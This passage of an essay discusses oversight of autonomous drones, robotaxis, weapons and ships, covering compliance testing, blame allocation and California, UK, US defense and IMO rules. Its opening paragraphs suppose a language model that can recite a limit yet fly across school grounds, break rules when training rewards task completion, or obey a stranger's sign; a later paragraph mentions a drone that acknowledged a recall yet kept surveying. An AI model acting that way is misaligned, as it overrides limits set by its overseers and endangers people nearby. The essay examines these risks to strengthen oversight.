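A supervisor can give a language model a new limit without retraining it. The model may also follow unstated rules because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. For example, it may avoid landing a drone on a picnic blanket even if nobody mentioned picnics. A program trained only on delivery points has no way to learn that rule.

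But the written rule is only one of the inputs the model uses to choose its next action. A geofence monitor can block a bad command, whereas nothing in a language model's structure forces its output to comply with a rule it has been given. The model has to recognise that the rule applies, work out from the images where the school grounds begin, and keep applying the rule throughout a long flight. It could repeat the rule correctly when asked and still choose a path across the playing field. And if its developers trained it further with rewards for finishing tasks, it may again break the rule when doing so earns enough reward.

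A model that reads signs through a camera might also treat a stranger's sign as an order, so it needs the check that Briggs and Scheutz propose on who is giving the order.

Neither the X-62A dogfights nor Hamilton's story involved a language model, so neither shows how often one keeps to its limits. Researchers would have to measure that separately, by having a language model steer a real or simulated vehicle under a stated limit.

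A useful test has to include trips on which the limit gets in the way. Suppose researchers run 100 simulated deliveries, and on 90 of them the quickest route never touches the school. A model that ignored the rule completely could still comply on at least 90% of trips. The researchers should therefore report the other ten separately, and repeat all 100 without the sentence to find out what it changed. The results might be these (invented) figures:

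| Quickest route | Breaches with the rule stated | Breaches without it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the school (90 trips) | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses the school (10 trips) | 4 | 9 |

When the rule is stated, overall compliance is 96%, but it is only 60% on the trips where the rule mattered. Stating the rule prevented five of nine breaches, but a school would be unlikely to accept the remaining four.

The number of completed deliveries also matters, because a drone that never takes off can't break a flight limit. The wording of instructions matters too. If a model follows "stay out of the school grounds" but not "avoid the school", its compliance depends on a choice of words that a busy supervisor won't think about. Simulated results then need checking on real vehicles. The Debrief quotes ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, as saying that the X-62A's first flights differed somewhat from the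 simulations, which he considered normal.

On a real drone, the researchers could state the rule in words and also load the school's boundary into a separate geofence monitor. The monitor would protect the children during the test and record how often the model tried to enter the grounds. The public accounts of the X-62A don't include a comparable count.

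## Who is answerable for the vehicle, and what do the rules require?

Two pilots sat in the X-62A while machine-learning programs flew it towards another jet. If the aircraft had collided, investigators would have asked why neither pilot used the switch that disengaged the program, even though the program was choosing the turns. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, call this an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one party has permission to act and another must answer for the result.

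The pilots can take the authority back with a switch, but only if they are watching closely enough to know when to use it, so the mismatch creates work. Neogi and her colleagues, most of them at NASA, give the example of electric aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on their wings. These can be hard to control while they slow down to land, so designers have proposed an automatic hover mode. If the mode engages by itself below a certain speed, the pilot has less flying to do but must keep checking the displays to see what the software has done.

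Neogi and colleagues point out that a report by the psychologist Paul Fitts called people poor passive monitors. Engineers often justify automation by citing the report for the broader claim that people are bad at monitoring. If people fail mainly when they have nothing to do except watch, whoever designed the job shares responsibility for the lapse.

Leaving people out also has a drawback. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of major incidents where pilots averted a possible catastrophe, and the pilots had no set procedure for over 45% of those malfunctions. Software that followed only written procedures would have had no instructions in those cases. These figures cover only successes, so they don't show how often pilots fail when they improvise.

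### The nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over the system, while the system keeps its reputation. She compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish argues that blaming the pilots hides how the automation shaped their mistakes.

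The prosecution after the Tempe crash fits much of this description. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. A grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody who had designed or managed the test faced charges, though Uber reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

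The operator had more control than Elish's term implies, since she had working brakes and had accepted the duty to watch the road. But the NTSB had found fault with both her and Uber. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed an offence, not how to divide the blame among everyone who contributed. A lapse recorded on camera is also much easier to prove than a bad decision made by several teams.

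### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that meaningful human control neither requires a person to always keep a hand on the controls nor is guaranteed by it. Their account has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

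Uber's software was enough on its own to fail the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a reason not to hit a person crossing the road, but the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so that reason didn't affect what the car did until it was too late. The tracing condition explains why it would be wrong to trace responsibility for the Lion Air Flight 610 crash no further than the pilots. Nobody had told them about MCAS, so the search for someone who understood it leads back to Boeing.

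In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government made the related argument that an operator who only presses a button reflexively to approve each strike exercises little judgement, even if they control every part of the weapon (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). American policy therefore refers to human judgement instead of human control.

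One objection is that the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A robotaxi passenger wants to reach the airport, a police officer wants the street clear, and residents want less traffic. Almost anything the car does will respond to somebody's reasons. In later work, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied by arranging reasons on a scale, from immediate ones such as a passenger's wish to turn left to distant ones such as society's interest in safe roads. A designer can ask which of these the car responds to when they conflict.

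The reply makes the condition easier to apply, but someone still has to decide which reasons take priority. Regulators partly decide this when they specify whose orders a vehicle must follow.

### Four sets of rules

Rules for weapons, robotaxis and cargo ships differ greatly in how precisely they do this.

| Rules | Who may give orders | How fast | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Within the time they intended | No penalty in the directive itself |
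| California's 2026 rules | Emergency officials, including police, firefighters and dispatchers | 30 seconds to answer them, two minutes to direct the fleet away | Notices without a set fine; limits on a permit, or its loss |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The user or licensed operator, and police | No number of seconds in the Act | Fines, loss of authorisation, prosecution for some offences |
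| International Maritime Organization code | The ship's master, who may be ashore | No fixed number of seconds | No penalty while the code is voluntary |

### Weapons that can't comply

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version was still current in spring 2026. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, along with some that need a person to pick the target. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as a drone boat that carries only cameras.

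Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

The second rule gives the weapon a safe default, but the weapon has to detect that it has reached a limit. If a navigation error made a drone's software misplace it by two kilometres, the software could treat a target outside the permitted area as inside it and continue. The directive addresses this mainly by requiring tests under realistic conditions, with an enemy who is trying to interfere. Any change to how the system operates, including one caused by machine learning, requires new tests. The X-62A team could fly an updated program within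 hours, but an armed aircraft under this rule would probably have to wait longer.

Three senior officials must approve a weapon covered by this review before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. Anyone who ignored the directive would be answerable under ordinary military law. Outsiders may never learn of a violation, since the results of most tests and reviews are secret.

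### California's two minutes

The California DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes one of the problems behind them. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

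Since 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether the officials phone or use the car's voice link. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, and the company must have remote staff who can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These duties apply to driverless vehicles that weigh less than 10,001 pounds when fully loaded.

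Officials can also clear an area of robotaxis by sending an emergency geofencing message. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets them send it by any commonly available means of communication and identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. At 25 mph a car covers 0.8 miles in that time, so a robotaxi several blocks away when the official sent the message could reach the scene before it receives the order.

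In its announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV said that vehicles already inside the zone "must exit". The adopted text is weaker and requires the company only to direct them to leave. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed the wording to match the underlying state law, after comments that the draft demanded more than the law did. A company could therefore send the order in 90 seconds and meet the time limit while its car sat in front of a fire engine for ten minutes. Recalling the drone would also have satisfied a rule like this, even though the drone acknowledged the recall and went back to surveying.

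Some cars will be unable to leave, for example because a fire hose lies across the road, so a strict duty to exit would be unfair. The rule could instead require the company to report every car that stayed inside and explain why.

### A ticket without a fine

Police can now issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The notice goes to the company, so nobody has to find a driver to hold responsible. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

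The California State Assembly briefing notes that the notice carries no set penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that counting its violations may be enough to change its behaviour. That depends on the count being complete. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send a copy to the DMV. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to the company's representative, and the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation.

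The DMV's power over permits matters more. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, the DMV settled for Cruise voluntarily halving its fleet. The DMV can now restrict the number of cars, the hours, the weather or the type of road, or require a person on board. It can impose these limits immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until then.

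During a traffic stop, remote staff must obey the police and must not make the car move unless an officer directs it. They also need a driver's licence, but the DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly that a foreign one counts. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). California limits the hours of remote drivers of heavy trucks but not those of remote drivers of robotaxis, although taxi drivers in the state may drive for no more than 12 hours before a long break.

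### Naming someone in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before an accident happens. Every approved vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the vehicle drives itself. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in a position to take the controls, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, including insurance, and becomes answerable for the driving again if the vehicle signals for a takeover and she doesn't respond in time.

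The Act doesn't set a number of seconds for the handover to the user-in-charge. The request must give her enough time to prepare, and the car must deal safely with a failure to respond. If the vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee each journey. The details of that oversight depend on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

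Regulators will be able to fine a company, order it to correct a problem, or suspend its authorisation. Giving them false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, is a crime, and the penalty is heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. The immunity protects users of approved vehicles, so it would have done little for the Tempe operator, who was supervising an experimental one.

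Working groups at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, have kept the traditional role of the master. They agreed that an autonomous ship must have a human master whatever its level of automation, though the master may be ashore. Several people may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, and that person must have the means to intervene. This makes it easy to identify who answers for the ship, but a master with only a screen and a poor satellite link could be blamed for an accident they had little power to prevent.

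The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The code is for cargo ships, so it would not apply to the small test vessel that hit a rower in Baltimore or to the Navy's drone boats.

### The number that companies keep to themselves

A rule about remote staff is hard to judge without knowing how much the vehicles depend on them. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in 2026 declined to disclose how often their vehicles need human help. According to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla's reply did not address the question.

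Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, since a rival could use the figure to estimate a company's staffing costs. But it doesn't explain why companies couldn't share the figure privately with a regulator or publish a range. Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to NHTSA that companies' refusals to disclose the figure raise questions about how autonomous the vehicles are. His office found no federal standards for this work.

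Outsiders can estimate an upper limit for Waymo. With 70 agents on duty and 30 seconds per answer (an invented figure), the staff could give at most 8,400 answers an hour. Spread over 3,000 cars, this is

8,400 / 3,000 = 2.8 answers per car per hour

The true average could be anywhere from almost zero to 2.8. Public information is consistent with a car that needs help once a month and with one that needs it every 25 minutes, but the two would behave very differently in a power or network outage.

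A high rate of requests for help wouldn't prove that a car was dangerous, because a cautiously designed car may request help with things it could have handled. The rate would be more useful alongside the number of wrong answers. Investigators know that an agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. One such error a year would be worrying if agents answered a thousand similar questions, but could be a very good rate if they answered a million. Nobody outside the company can tell which number is closer to the truth.

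California's new reports won't show how often vehicles request help from remote staff. The DMV no longer requires companies to report disengagements, in which a test driver or the company switched off the automated driving for safety. Companies must now report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. A stop doesn't count if the car continues after getting an answer from a remote agent. In the safety case they submit for a permit, companies must also describe their remote staff's response times and the average and maximum network delay, but the listed contents don't include the number of requests.

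The number also affects how fairly anyone can judge the agents. If a child had been hurt in Austin, the agent who answered "No" would have been the obvious person to blame, like the operator in Tempe. Whether she deserved the blame would depend partly on how many questions she had answered that shift and how long she had for each. A court could order Waymo to produce those records, but a school district deciding whether to trust the cars near its buses could only request them.
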